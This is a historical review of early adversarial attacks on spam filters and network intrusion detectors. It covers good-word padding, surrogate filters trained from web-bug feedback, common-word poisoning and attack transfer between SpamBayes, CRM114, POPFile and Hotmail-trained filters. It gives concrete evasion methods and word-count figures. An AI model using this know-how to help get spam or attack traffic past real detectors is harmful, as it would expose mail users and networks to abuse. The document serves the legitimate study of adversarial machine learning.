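# Early evidence of attack transfer in spam filtering and network intrusion detection

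## Statistical filters, anomaly detectors and three meanings of transfer

An attack on a machine-learning detector transfers when an input made to fool one detector also fools another. Deep-learning researchers named this effect in the 2010s, but relevant evidence from spam filtering and network intrusion detection is about a decade older. Spammers padded their messages with words from ordinary correspondence. In network intrusion detection, which monitors traffic for signs of a break-in, researchers reshaped attack traffic until its statistics matched those of normal traffic. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) lists spam-filter work from 2004 among the early known attacks of this family.

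The early experiments tested three kinds of transfer. Some took an attack message from one filter and tried it on another, some built an imitation of the detector under attack, and some used no detector until the attack was complete. To tell them apart, readers need to know something about how a detector scores a message or packet.

### How a spam filter scores a message

The first automatic filters used hand-written rules. In *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (1998), Sahami, Dumais and colleagues objected that such rules needed constant retuning and gave no degree of confidence. They instead trained a filter on labelled mail. Their filter reduces each message to a list of features, which in the simplest case records which words appear but not their order.

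Call that list X, with one entry Xᵢ for each word. The filter needs the odds that a message with this list is spam and not ham, the colloquial name for legitimate email. Bayes' theorem gives them:

P(spam | X) / P(ham | X) = P(spam) · P(X | spam) / ( P(ham) · P(X | ham) )

The trouble lies in P(X | spam), the probability of that exact combination of words among spam messages. Counting cannot supply it, because hardly any combination turns up twice. A naive Bayes filter gets round this with an assumption: within spam, and separately within ham, each word occurs independently of all the others. The probability of the combination is then a product of one probability per word, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

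log-odds of spam = log( P(spam) / P(ham) ) + Σᵢ log( P(Xᵢ | spam) / P(Xᵢ | ham) )

Each term in the sum is the weight of one word. Words more common in spam have positive weights, and words more common in ham have negative ones. Lowd and Meek conclude in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005) that the whole filter amounts to a set of weights and a threshold, which is what matters for attacks.

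*Email Spam Filtering* (Cormack, 2008) gives an example in which the word "money" occurs in 100 of 1,000 spam messages and 5 of 1,000 ham messages. The odds that a message containing "money" is spam are therefore 20 to 1, and the word's weight is the natural logarithm of 20, about 3.0. The absence of "money" has odds of 900 to 995, with a logarithm of only about −0.1, which is why many filters ignore absent words. If the word "minutes" occurred in 10 of the spam messages and 80 of the ham, its weight would be log(10/80), about −2.1, and a message with both words would score 0.9. In the spam literature, "minutes" is a "good word", meaning one that lowers the score because it is more common in legitimate mail.

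The threshold is a separate choice. Sahami and colleagues blocked a message only when its probability of being spam exceeded 99.9%, because losing a legitimate message harms a user more than reading spam. A probability of 99.9% equals odds of 999 to 1, or log-odds of 6.9. Subtracting 6.9 from every log-odds score moves the threshold to 0 without changing which messages the filter blocks, which makes filters easier to compare.

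A spammer can exploit this sum by adding good words. The sales pitch usually has to stay in the message, along with its positive weights, but the spammer can add as many good words as will fit, and each one lowers the total by a fixed amount regardless of what else the message contains.

### The same form with different weights

The independence assumption is false, as its users knew. Cormack points out that "sildenafil" is much more likely to occur in messages that also contain "Viagra", in both spam and ham. If two words always occur together, each with odds of 20 to 1, naive Bayes adds the log-odds of 3.0 twice and arrives at odds of 400 to 1, although the evidence supports only 20 to 1.

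A maximum entropy filter, better known outside text classification as logistic regression, uses the same sum and threshold but sets the weights differently. It fits all the weights together, choosing those that make the labels of the training messages most probable given their words. Cormack describes a simple procedure that starts every weight at zero and goes through the training mail one message at a time. For each message, it uses the current weights to compute the probability p that the message is spam, then adds a small multiple of (label − p) to the weight of every word present, where the label is 1 for spam and 0 for ham. If the prediction is already nearly right, the weights hardly change. In the idealised case of the inseparable pair, each word ends with a weight of 1.5, so together they contribute the correct total of 3.0.

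Two filters trained on the same mail can differ in how strongly they count a word as evidence of ham. Naive Bayes sets each word's weight from that word's own counts. A maximum entropy filter may give a word almost no weight, even if it is much more common in ham than in spam, when other words already provide the same evidence. An attacker's best word list for one filter therefore need not be the best for the other, although the two lists will probably overlap considerably.

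### Detectors that learn only from normal data

Intrusion detection often lacks the labelled examples that are abundant in spam filtering. Ordinary traffic is easy to record, but it is hard to assemble a representative collection of attacks that includes those not yet invented. An anomaly detector therefore learns a model of normal data alone, scores new data by how far they depart from it, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a cutoff. Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar (2009), in *Anomaly Detection*, class this as semi-supervised learning because the training labels cover only the normal class. They also list a persistent difficulty with the method, which is that malicious adversaries adapt to make their actions look normal.

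PAYL is a recurring example in the early attack literature. Wang and Stolfo introduced it in *Anomalous Payload-based Network Intrusion Detection* (2004) to catch worms on their first appearance, before anyone had written signatures for them. It learns how often each of the 256 byte values occurs in normal packets of a given length sent to a given service, and flags a packet whose byte frequencies are too far from that profile.

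Adding more good words always helps an attacker against a filter that uses a weighted sum of words, but a detector that uses a profile also counts excess as a departure. A packet stuffed with a byte that is common in normal traffic becomes suspicious once that byte is more common than usual. The attacker has to match proportions, which requires an estimate of the profile. Wang and Stolfo thought that making this estimate from outside would be a serious obstacle, and their argument for resistance depended on it. They reasoned that the profile is specific to a site, and that an attacker would have to record traffic for a long time, analyse it as the detector does, and then work out how to pad the attack to fit.

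### Evasion, poisoning, target and surrogate

Padding a spam message or a packet is an evasion attack. The attacker changes an input so that a trained detector misses it, without changing the detector. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the training data so that the detector learns incorrectly. NIST distinguishes the two by when they happen, with poisoning during training and evasion after deployment.

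Evasion and poisoning can overlap in a working mail system. Some filters add each message they classify to their own training data, and Cormack warns that an error there can end up "blessing" a particular kind of spam as legitimate. A message that evades such a filter can then also help poison its training data. The experiments on transfer mostly avoid this complication by holding the detector fixed during testing.

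The target is the detector the attacker wants to fool. A surrogate is a detector the attacker builds or owns and uses in the target's place. The attacker can inspect every weight in the surrogate and try as many versions of a message as time allows, without sending anything to the target. Transfer concerns whether the resulting attack also works on the target. Experimenters have framed this question in three ways that require different evidence.

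### Three meanings of transfer

Direct transfer, the simplest of the three meanings, is when an input made to evade one detector is tried unchanged on another. To test for it, an experimenter would collect spam that filters A and B both block, alter each message using only A until A lets it through, then measure the share of altered messages that B also passes. The experimenter would also need to test the same messages padded with an equal number of random words, since otherwise a high share might mean only that B is easy to fool. B must not be used to make the attack or to choose which messages to report.

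In surrogate estimation, an attacker who cannot inspect the target classifier trains a substitute on similar data and designs the attack against the substitute. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, by Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013, with an online edition in 2017), describes this as a "limited knowledge" attack. The attacker knows which features the target uses and what kind of learning algorithm produced it, but has neither the trained classifier nor its training data. The attacker does have a separate sample from the same source, such as recorded network traffic or spam and legitimate email from another collection. The attacker uses this sample to train a surrogate with a scoring function ĝ, then searches for the altered input x that minimizes ĝ(x) while staying within a fixed distance of the original. If the attacker can query the target, its outputs can also serve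 as labels for training the surrogate.

The method is simple for a filter that sums weights. In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a study of Android malware detection, an attacker with limited knowledge uses the surrogate's estimated weights in place of the target's real ones. An experiment to test this method splits data from one source, trains the target and surrogate on separate parts, and compares how well attacks fitted to each succeed against the target. Varying the amount of surrogate data shows how much an attacker would need to collect. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) reports that an attacker using a surrogate can reliably evade a target without knowing its exact decision function.

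Both kinds of experiment end by moving an input from one detector to another, so NIST describes transfer in general as training a substitute model, attacking it and moving the attack to the target. The two are still worth distinguishing because a surrogate is designed to resemble its target. A successful attack through a surrogate shows that similar data are enough to imitate that target, but it is much weaker evidence about two detectors that different people built from different data for their own purposes. *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* (2017), a paper on attacks through surrogates, addresses part of this gap by testing whether its attack still works when the surrogate and target are different types of model.

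An attacker prepares a public-statistics attack without using a detector. Lowd and Meek made word lists by comparing how often words occur in public collections of English, such as news articles, with how often they occur in a public archive of spam. Only afterwards did they check the weights that two filters gave those words. Such an experiment must fix the list before anyone consults a filter, and should compare it with randomly chosen words. If the list works on both filters, they have learnt some of the same facts about English and spam, but no attack has moved from one to the other, because the list was made without using either.

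Lowd and Meek remark that ranking words by their ratio of frequencies is very close to how naive Bayes computes its weights. With the filter's exact training data and settings, an attacker could recover the weights themselves. A frequency-ratio list is therefore nearly a crude naive Bayes surrogate. It still belongs with public statistics, because nobody trained a classifier on labelled mail or checked a message against one, but its success is not wholly unrelated to surrogate estimation.

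### A message on two filters

Suppose two filters each give a spam message a score of 2.0 and block anything above 0. A spammer who can inspect only filter A adds three words that A counts as good.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Word 1 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Word 2 | −0.7 | −1.2 |
| Word 3 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Score with three words | −0.2 (passes) | 0.3 (blocked) |
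| Word 4 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Score with four words | −0.5 (passes) | −0.2 (passes) |

All three words are good on both filters, but the attack still fails to transfer. The words lower the score by 2.2 on A but only 1.7 on B, a shortfall of 0.5, and the message cleared A's threshold by a margin of only 0.2. Adding the fourth word raises the margin on A to 0.5 and happens to narrow the shortfall on B to 0.3, so the message gets past both filters. Because the two starting scores are equal, the attack in this example transfers exactly when the margin on A is at least as large as the shortfall on B.

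The arithmetic is the same for all three meanings of transfer. It describes direct transfer if A and B are two companies' filters, surrogate estimation if the spammer trained A to imitate B, and a public-statistics attack if the spammer took the four words from a newspaper corpus before using either filter.

Overlapping training data reduces the shortfall, because filters trained on the same mail, or on mail with similar word frequencies, tend to give a word a weight of the same sign and roughly similar size. A margin beyond A's threshold covers the disagreement that remains. A spammer who stops as soon as a message passes A has almost no margin, and A's response gives no indication that the fourth word is needed. Biggio and colleagues also advise attackers against stopping there, because a slight adjustment of the threshold would catch an input that only just crosses it. *Adequacy of the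 Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* builds in a margin by applying fifteen rounds of changes to every sample on the surrogate, since a sample may not evade the surrogate and the target at the same point.

A larger margin on A does not always help the message pass B. If the fourth word had weighed −0.3 on A and +0.2 on B, the message would have ended at −0.5 on A and 0.5 on B, further from passing B than before. Most of this risk comes from rare words. Cormack notes that small counts give unreliable odds, and that filters commonly add 1 to each count to steady them. With that correction, a word seen in three ham messages and no spam has a weight of log(1/4), about −1.4. In another organisation's mail, the same word might occur in one spam message and no ham, which gives log(2/1), about +0.7. The weight of a word that occurs hundreds of times in both spam and ham will seldom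 change sign between two similar bodies of mail.

Biggio and colleagues encountered the general form of this problem. An attack that only lowers the surrogate's score can move into regions with little or no training data, where the surrogate's score is a poor predictor of the target's. They added a term to the attacker's objective that rewards resemblance to known legitimate samples. This makes the surrogate's score more reliable, but the attacker must change the input more to lower the score by the same amount.

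## Whether a stranger can guess another user's good words, 2002 to 2004

Padding a message with good words helps a spammer only if the spammer knows which words are good. In 2002, people were asking how long the new statistical filters would keep working. The programmer Paul Graham, whose earlier essay had inspired some of those filters, argued in *Will Filters Kill Spam?* (2002) that no spammer could know which words were good.

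Graham's own filter gives every word a spam probability. If "cash" occurs in 200 of 1,000 spam messages and 3 of 500 legitimate ones, its probability is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.006), or 0.971. To judge a new message, the filter picks the fifteen words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5 and combines them as naive Bayes would. The sum of word weights therefore has only fifteen terms, and a padding word counts only if it is one of the fifteen words picked. A neutral word such as "onion", Graham's example, is never picked. Very good words are, and a spammer would not need many. With eight words at 0.99 and seven at 0.01, the combined probability of spam is 0.99, and replacing one of the bad words with a good one lowers it to 0.01.

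Graham argued that the words that count most strongly as ham are the names of a person's friends and family and the terms used in that person's work. These words differ for each recipient, and Graham thought spammers had no way to find them out. By this reasoning, attacks would not transfer between users, because a list of words that got spam past one person's filter would not help it past another's.

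In *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003) offered reasoning and his own inbox as evidence, not an experiment. He reported that in August 2003 his filter still caught over 99.7% of spam, although spammers had begun to add random dictionary words and passages from books or news articles. Most of the random words had never occurred in his mail, so his filter gave them a near-neutral default spam probability of 0.4. The passages did not look like spam, but they did not look much like his correspondence either. He warned that the padding might get better.

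Graham's argument shows that the best good words are private, but ordinary words might still be slightly good for nearly everyone. Slightly good words are useless against a filter that counts fifteen words, but they could add up against one that counts a hundred or more. The argument also assumes that people train their own filters, yet in the same essay Graham urged AOL and Microsoft to ship filters already trained on mail from all their users. Those users would then all have started with the same good words.

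A small test from October 2002 suggests that colleagues, at least, share good words. Pickett (2002), in *Testing against someone else's corpora*, trained the open-source filter SpamBayes on 400 legitimate messages from one employee of a firm and 400 spam messages sent to the firm, then ran it on the mail of two other employees. It wrongly flagged 14 of their 482 legitimate messages and caught all 23 spam messages, which came from only one of the two mailboxes. Among the strongest signs that a message was legitimate was the firm's own address in the sender line, which an outsider would know from any one employee's email address. To work on a colleague's mail, the filter must have relied on words the two people share, though Pickett was not testing an attack.

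### Ten thousand messages to one inbox

John Graham-Cumming tested whether added words could get spam past POPFile, his open-source naive Bayes mail sorter, and presented the results at the MIT Spam Conference in January 2004. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) later summarised the two attacks he had tried. In the passive attack, the spammer adds words without learning what happens to the message. Graham-Cumming added random words to a short spam message, and POPFile let through 0.04% of the resulting messages.

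In the active attack, the spammer finds out which messages get through. According to the BBC story excerpted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), Graham-Cumming sent himself the same message 10,000 times, each time with a fixed number of random words added. Each copy contained a web bug, a remote image that a mail program fetches when it displays the message. The sender can see from the request for the image that the message got through. Graham-Cumming used this feedback to train a second, "evil" filter on the added words, and found a small set of words that could get the spam past POPFile.

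The evil filter was a surrogate in the sense used for later attacks. In a 2023 blog post, Graham-Cumming described the idea as using one machine-learning filter to learn the characteristics of an identical one, and connected it with what researchers now call adversarial machine learning. The evil filter took its labels from the target's own decisions, and he used its words against that same target. The experiment shows that 10,000 queries can reveal one filter's good words, but it does not measure transfer between users because he did not try the words on anyone else's filter.

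The attack also depends entirely on feedback. Graham-Cumming noted that a mail program defeats it by not loading remote images. In *POPFile vs. POPFile*, Jeff Atwood welcomed Microsoft's decision to block them by default in Outlook Express for that reason.

### Berkshire, Marriott and the public record

The successful words included "Berkshire" and "Marriott". In a discussion on the Python mailing list in February 2004, Robin Becker found it strange that a filter should favour them, but Tim Peters, a SpamBayes developer, did not. Peters (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, guessed that Graham-Cumming might have gone to a conference in Berkshire and stayed at the Marriott there, which would make the words good for him and for hardly anyone else. Peters thought personal filters were hard to beat partly because a spammer has to deduce the recipient's good words, not his own. On this reading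 the experiment supported Graham, because the words worked by being specific to Graham-Cumming, and finding them took thousands of messages to one person.

Skip Montanaro (2004), replying in the same thread, thought the 10,000 messages were unnecessary because a spammer could take words from the web pages, newsgroup posts and archived list messages under Graham-Cumming's name. Spammers already ran programs that collected email addresses from web pages. Such a program could also store a few unusual words from each page alongside the address, and after finding the same address several times it would have a decent list of words to use on that person. The method did not have to work for everybody, because spammers gain from any rise in the share of spam that people open.

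Graham-Cumming (2004) answered that he had tried this. Around 40% of the uncommon words he found near his email address on the web were "pure ham" to his filter. The method worked less well than feedback, but he considered it practical. He gave no delivery rate, and the figure describes one person with an unusually large public record. Even so, it is direct evidence against the strong form of Graham's claim, because it shows that a stranger could find some of a user's private good words without sending that user anything.

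Peters described an easier trick, which he had seen in real spam, though very rarely. The spammer replies to a message that the target has posted to a public list and keeps the original subject and text, which almost certainly contain some of that person's good words. Peters doubted this would be profitable, because it costs far more than sending one message to millions of addresses, and a recipient who finds an advertisement in an apparent reply is more likely to be angry than to buy.

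All these methods target one person at a time. Becker (2004) raised the possibility that mattered more for bulk mail. Spammers might know the general distribution of the mail that people filter, and although each filter may be unique, filters can still be biased. Later that month, SpamBayes developers reached the same point in a discussion Tony Meyer had started about noise in spam. Peters looked up the random words in his latest spam and found that his filter had no record of most of them. Four, including "thunderstorm" and "platypus", had appeared only in earlier spam, so they counted against the message. Seth Goodman agreed that differences in people's vocabulary would protect them in the end, but added that they would "have some trouble" if anybody could find a set of words that were good for many people. He was not sure it could be done.

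Mark Hammond pointed out that people notice padding when it happens to contain words their filters treat as good. They conclude that padding works because they never see the hundreds of padded messages their filters caught. Hammond still thought padding could be worthwhile to the spammer even if it helped with only a fraction of a percent of recipients.

### The same messages on SpamBayes and CRM114

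In the summer of 2004, Wittel and Wu of the University of California, Davis, tried words that might be good for many people. In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, they reasoned that random dictionary words fail because few of them are likely to be good, and that words from a list of common English should do better. They thought Graham-Cumming's active attack took too much effort to use against a single user, but might be worth it against a large group that shares one filter configuration. Such groups existed. Blosser and Josephsen (2004), in *Scalable Centralized Bayesian Spam Mitigation with Bogofilter*, described a centralised system built on another open-source filter.

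Wittel and Wu trained two filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, on the same 3,000 spam messages and 3,000 ham messages from public collections. They took one spam message that both filters caught, an advertisement for spyware removal consisting of a sentence and a link. They added 10, 25, 50, 100, 200, 300 or 400 random words to it, making 1,000 versions for each number of words. They did this once with words from a dictionary, as a baseline, and once with words from the common list, after removing some that seemed typical of spam. Both filters then scored every version.

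CRM114 caught all of them. SpamBayes, which answers "spam", "ham" or "unsure", gave these results per 1,000 messages:

| Words added | Dictionary words: spam / unsure / ham | Common words: spam / unsure / ham |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 999 / 1 / 0 | 1,000 / 0 / 0 |
| 25 | 937 / 63 / 0 | 772 / 228 / 0 |
| 50 | 484 / 516 / 0 | 16 / 984 / 0 |
| 100 | 22 / 978 / 0 | 0 / 57 / 943 |
| 200 | 0 / 731 / 269 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |
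| 300 | 0 / 171 / 829 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |
| 400 | 0 / 142 / 858 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |

With 100 common words added, SpamBayes passed 943 of the 1,000 messages as ham. Even 400 dictionary words got fewer messages through, so using common words cut the padding needed to about a quarter. The choice of words therefore had an effect beyond the length of the padding.

Later summaries make the attack look stronger than these results do. According to Graham-Cumming's 2006 review, adding 50 common words or 100 dictionary words gets spam past SpamBayes. At those lengths, the filter classified none of the messages as ham but marked 984 and 978 of them, respectively, as "unsure". Whether those messages got past the filter depends on how a user's mail program handles unsure messages. To get spam classified as ham, a spammer needed 100 common words or several hundred dictionary words.

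By the definitions used here, Wittel and Wu's experiment is a public-statistics attack, not a test of direct transfer. They took words from a general list and tested the same messages on SpamBayes and CRM114 side by side, rather than using SpamBayes to shape the messages and then trying the survivors on CRM114. They did not explain how they decided which words to remove from the list, so some knowledge of spam went into it. The attack succeeded against one filter and failed completely against the other, so common words are not good words for every statistical filter.

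### Why CRM114 held

The filters differ in what they count. According to a USENIX conference report, CRM114 breaks a message into single words, runs of consecutive words, and words that occur within a certain distance of each other. Random padding from a list of common words contains many words that occur in legitimate mail but few combinations that do, so most of what CRM114 extracts from it would be little or no evidence that the message is legitimate. Wittel and Wu suspected that some combinations even counted as evidence of spam, because CRM114's median score moved further towards spam as they added more common words.

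That explanation is plausible, but the experiment cannot confirm it because the filters were also trained differently. Wittel and Wu trained SpamBayes on all 6,000 messages and CRM114 only on the ones it got wrong, as its documentation recommended. Yerazunis, who wrote CRM114, had adopted this practice because the program kept its counts in very small counters (*CRM114 in November breaks 99.9%*, 2002). A filter trained this way learns from far fewer legitimate messages, so it may never gather much evidence that ordinary words indicate ham. CRM114's resistance could come from its features, its training, or both.

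Wittel and Wu's use of a single base message limits their result more than the thousands of test messages suggest. In the slides for their talk, they noted that 10,000 variants gave the same result as 1,000. More variants reduce only the uncertainty from the random choice of words, which was already small. Every variant contained the same sentence and link, and every score came from the same training mail, so the figure of 943 in 1,000 precisely measures only how one message fared on one copy of SpamBayes. A longer advertisement, with more bad words to offset, might have needed much more padding. The slides list other base messages as future work. They also mention that Bogofilter showed a "similar vulnerability", but give no figures.

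The base message also had almost no headers. A real message collects a "Received" line from each server that handles it, and filters use those lines as evidence. Kenny Pitt, another SpamBayes user, asked how much difference the missing headers would have made. In *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, a thread on the developers' list, Pitt (2004) also doubted the training data. He expected 3,000 ham messages from a public collection to contain many more common words than one person's mail does. If so, the experiment had given SpamBayes a set of good words that no real user's copy would have.

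### A rerun on one person's own mail

Pitt's doubt led to the most informative result of the episode, which never became a paper. In the same thread, Meyer (2004) added that Wittel and Wu had taken their ham and spam from different collections, which he thought bad practice, and wrote a script to repeat the test. Meyer ran it first on mail from the public collections and then on his own mail, with the same base message each time. He also tried three training regimes: training on everything, training on every message that the filter had not already scored near one extreme ("nonedge"), and training only on mistakes and unsure messages. These are his results with 100 common words added, per 1,000 messages:

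| Training mail | Regime | Score of unpadded message | Spam | Unsure | Ham |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Everything | 0.93 | 0 | 219 | 781 |
| Public | Nonedge | 0.90 | 0 | 15 | 985 |
| Public | Mistakes and unsure | 0.87 | 0 | 2 | 998 |
| Meyer's own | Everything | 0.998 | 505 | 495 | 0 |
| Meyer's own | Nonedge | 0.99 | 719 | 281 | 0 |
| Meyer's own | Mistakes and unsure | 0.9998 | 780 | 220 | 0 |

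When trained on Meyer's own mail, SpamBayes passed none of the attack messages as ham at any length up to 400 words. The program and the attack were the same in every row, so the difference must come from the training mail. This is the closest thing to a test of Graham's claim in these years, and it supports him, because the words that worked against a filter trained on a public archive did not work against one trained on Meyer's mail.

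Part of the difference may come from the unpadded message's starting score, which was 0.87 to 0.93 after training on public mail and about 0.99 or higher after training on Meyer's, so the padding had further to bring it down. That cannot be the whole explanation, because under the nonedge regime on Meyer's mail, SpamBayes classified 706 messages as spam with 50 added words and 954 with 400. Past a certain point, adding more common words made the message look more like spam, which means that many of them leaned towards spam in Meyer's filter.

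In the rerun on public mail, SpamBayes let more messages through as ham when trained only on mistakes and unsure messages than when trained on everything. This makes it less likely that error-only training explains why CRM114 withstood the attack, and more likely that its use of word combinations does, though Meyer did not test CRM114.

Epler (2004), a third user in the same thread, looked up the 100 most common English words in his own SpamBayes database. He found that many leaned towards spam and few were more than slightly good, but this result is less clear than he thought. "Company" had occurred in 152 spam messages and 27 ham, and "would" in 428 and 507. These are raw counts, and his database apparently held much more spam than ham, since even "the" had occurred in 1,886 spam messages and 1,101 ham. If the counts for "the" roughly reflect the sizes of his spam and ham collections, "would"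 has a spam probability of about 0.33, rather than the 0.46 calculated from raw counts. SpamBayes ignored words between 0.4 and 0.6, so it would have counted "would" as mildly good, along with "but", "which" and "use". The top 100 words are also only a small part of Wittel and Wu's list, which Meyer said was 10,000 words long.

The attack worked on one public archive, but one real mailbox resisted it. This is weak evidence about email users in general, but it suggests that testing on public mail can greatly overstate how well an attack transfers to individuals.

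### Common words as poison

In a March 2004 technical report, *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, Henry Stern, Justin Mason and Michael Shepherd argued, contrary to Graham's intuition, that speakers of a language share a core vocabulary. They started from Zipf's law, the observation that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so that a small set of words makes up much of what anybody writes. They took a list of the 1,000 most common English words from a website for language learners and compared it with Ling-Spam, a public collection of 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. Of the 1,000 words, 982 occurred in the collection, and they made up 43% of its words.

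This shows that a stranger can guess many of the words a person uses, but those may not be good words, since a word that everyone uses may be just as common in spam.

The distinction matters less for the attack that Stern and colleagues had in mind, because they meant to poison the filter rather than slip a message past it. They added 100 random words from the list to the body of every spam message and two to its subject line, in both the training and test mail. They then trained naive Bayes filters on nine tenths of the collection and tested them on the remaining tenth, repeating this for each tenth. They report precision, the share of messages classed as spam that are spam, and recall, the share of spam that the filter catches.

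| Filter | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All words, no poison | 0.847 | 0.996 |
| All words, poison | 0.671 | 1.000 |
| Selected words, no poison | 0.945 | 0.996 |
| Selected words, poison | 0.845 | 1.000 |

These rates mean that, without feature selection, the number of legitimate messages classed as spam rose from roughly 87 to 235, while the number of spam messages that got through fell from two to none. The attack harmed users by making the filter reject more of their real mail.

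The word weights explain why. With 100 draws from a list of 1,000, any given word appears in the body of roughly one spam message in ten. In the earlier example, "minutes" was a good word with a weight of about −2.1. The attack raises its count from 10 to about 104 in every 1,000 spam messages but leaves it at 80 in every 1,000 ham messages, so its weight becomes log(104/80), or about +0.3, and it is no longer a good word. Every message that contains it now looks more like spam, including legitimate ones.

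The same mechanism limits evasion by common words. Pitt had expected continued training to turn common words neutral or bad once enough spam contained them. Many spammers will use a list of words that many users' filters treat as good, and users who retrain on the spam they receive will make the list less effective.

Stern and colleagues did not consider their attack an immediate danger. Filters already trained on clean mail would change slowly, and all the most active spammers would have to take part. Each would have a reason to defect, because leaving the poison out would get more of their mail delivered than the others'. The experiment also used one collection rather than separate users' mail, so the claim that the attack would work on all speakers of a language rests on their overlap in vocabulary.

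Their proposed defence builds Graham's argument into the filter. The simplest remedy, ignoring the most common words altogether, would throw away evidence and leave some messages with hardly any usable text. They preferred to weight each word by its "trustworthiness", which depends on whether a stranger could guess that the word belongs to a particular user's vocabulary. (Their printed definition makes a word more trustworthy the easier it is to guess, but their use of the term requires the reverse.) The filter would pull the spam probabilities of easily guessed words towards 0.5, where they have little influence, and leave those of hard-to-guess words unchanged, so an attacker who knows only the language could do little to lower a message's spam score.

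Stern and colleagues named familiar proper names and personal interests as words that a stranger would find virtually impossible to guess. Graham-Cumming had reported a month earlier that about 40% of the uncommon words near his address on the web were pure ham to his filter. For someone with a public record like his, some of the words that this defence trusts most would be among the easiest for a spammer to look up. Stern and colleagues did not test the idea or specify how a filter should estimate what a stranger can guess.

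## Good-word attacks on naive Bayes and maximum entropy filters, 2005

When a mail provider runs one filter for everybody, a spammer who finds that filter's good words can use them on every customer, so Graham's argument that good words are private does not apply. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek measured how many good words a spammer needs against such a filter, and how many test messages it takes to find them. They attacked a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, and gave both the same mail and the same features, so differences in the results come from the way each filter sets its weights. Wittel and Wu's two filters had differed in both features and training.

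### A common unit for word weights

The mail came from Hotmail users who had volunteered to label some of their messages as spam or legitimate. Each user had labelled too few to train a personal filter, so Lowd and Meek pooled 500,000 messages from before May 2004 for training. They tested on 10,000 messages that a different set of users received in the first eight days of May. The features were the words in subject lines and bodies, plus many header properties. The filters used only the features that occurred at least ten times in the training mail, which came to just under 290,000.

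Lowd and Meek set each filter's threshold so that it wrongly blocked 10% of legitimate mail. They admit that this rate sounds excessive, but attribute part of it to users who mislabel messages or disagree about what spam is. At this setting, the maximum entropy filter let through 31% less spam than naive Bayes. They also briefly tried a 5% rate and found the filters easier to attack, so a provider that blocks less legitimate mail would probably be more vulnerable.

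Raw weights from the two filters are not comparable, partly because naive Bayes counts overlapping evidence more than once and so produces more extreme scores. Lowd and Meek therefore rescaled each filter's weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. Adding a word with a weight of −0.01 then lowers that message's score by 1% of the amount needed to get it past the filter. Adding words whose weights sum to −1 gets it through, and would do the same for the half of blocked spam that scores lower. If the words on a list average −0.005, a spammer needs 200 of them.

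### Lists made from public text

Lowd and Meek tried three passive attacks, in which the spammer must guess which words are good. The dictionary attack adds random dictionary words. The frequent-word attack adds the most common words in a body of ordinary English, on the assumption that legitimate mail resembles it. The frequency-ratio attack adds words that are much more common in the English text than in a public archive of spam.

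Lowd and Meek used four collections of English text: Reuters news articles from 1987, the written and spoken parts of the British National Corpus, and USENET newsgroup posts from 1992. Most lists had 1,000 words. For USENET, they had only the 1,000 most common words, which they reduced to 865 by merging variants, and they took the 250 with the highest ratios. The spam was from April 2004, just before the filters' training data ended. The ratio lists contain only ordinary dictionary words, and none of the personal names that Graham expected to be the best good words.

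Lowd and Meek did not pad any messages for this test. They looked up each list's words in each filter, took the typical weight, and worked out how many such words would sum to −1:

| Words added | Source | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Dictionary | none suffice | none suffice |
| Frequent | Reuters | 1,350 | 1,420 |
| Frequent | Written English | 1,920 | 2,110 |
| Frequent | Spoken English | 1,470 | 1,040 |
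| Frequent | USENET | 898 | 845 |
| High ratio | Reuters | 112 | 735 |
| High ratio | Written English | 133 | 305 |
| High ratio | Spoken English | 159 | 256 |
| High ratio | USENET | 257 | 149 |

Random words fail because their average weight is positive on both filters. Adding about 132 of them would move the median spam message one unit further above the naive Bayes threshold. Lowd and Meek adopt Graham-Cumming's explanation that most mail was spam by then, and so much of it contained random words that a random word had become evidence of spam.

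The word counts are extrapolations, and some exceed the number of words in the lists they are based on. Only one of the frequent-word attacks, USENET against maximum entropy, needs fewer words than its list contains. The USENET ratio list has 250 words, slightly fewer than the 257 needed against naive Bayes. The paper describes the typical weight as an average in one place and a median in another, and the two could differ substantially for a list with a few very heavily weighted words.

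### Why the best list for one filter is the worst for the other

Each row of the table gives one list's score on both filters, so it shows how well a set of public words carries over from one filter to the other. All four ratio lists lower the score on both filters, but their order of effectiveness is reversed. From Reuters to USENET, they get steadily weaker against naive Bayes and steadily stronger against maximum entropy.

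The difference is large enough to determine whether an attack works. On these figures, 112 words from the Reuters list get half the spam that naive Bayes blocks past that filter, but they are only 15% of what is needed to do the same against the maximum entropy filter. The 149 USENET words that are enough against the maximum entropy filter are 58% of what is needed against naive Bayes. Both filters were trained on the same half-million messages, which should make them more likely to agree.

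Lowd and Meek report in their abstract that adding 150 words or fewer will get half of blocked spam past either filter. This is true, but each filter requires a different list, and a spammer who does not know which filter is in use cannot tell which list to choose. The safest choice in the table is the spoken-English list, which needs 256 words to get half of blocked spam past whichever filter is in use. Later accounts tend to omit this detail. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025), for example, states that a relatively small number of well-chosen words can trick filters such as naive Bayes and maximum entropy models, which could be taken to mean that the same words trick both.

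The paper reports the reversal without explaining it. The likely cause is that naive Bayes rewards an extreme ratio even when the word is rare, whereas a maximum entropy filter gives heavy weights only to words that have occurred often enough to matter. Lowd and Meek trained theirs with a Gaussian prior, a penalty that pulls every weight towards zero. Under such a prior with variance σ², training ends when each word's weight satisfies

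weight = σ² · Σ (label − p)

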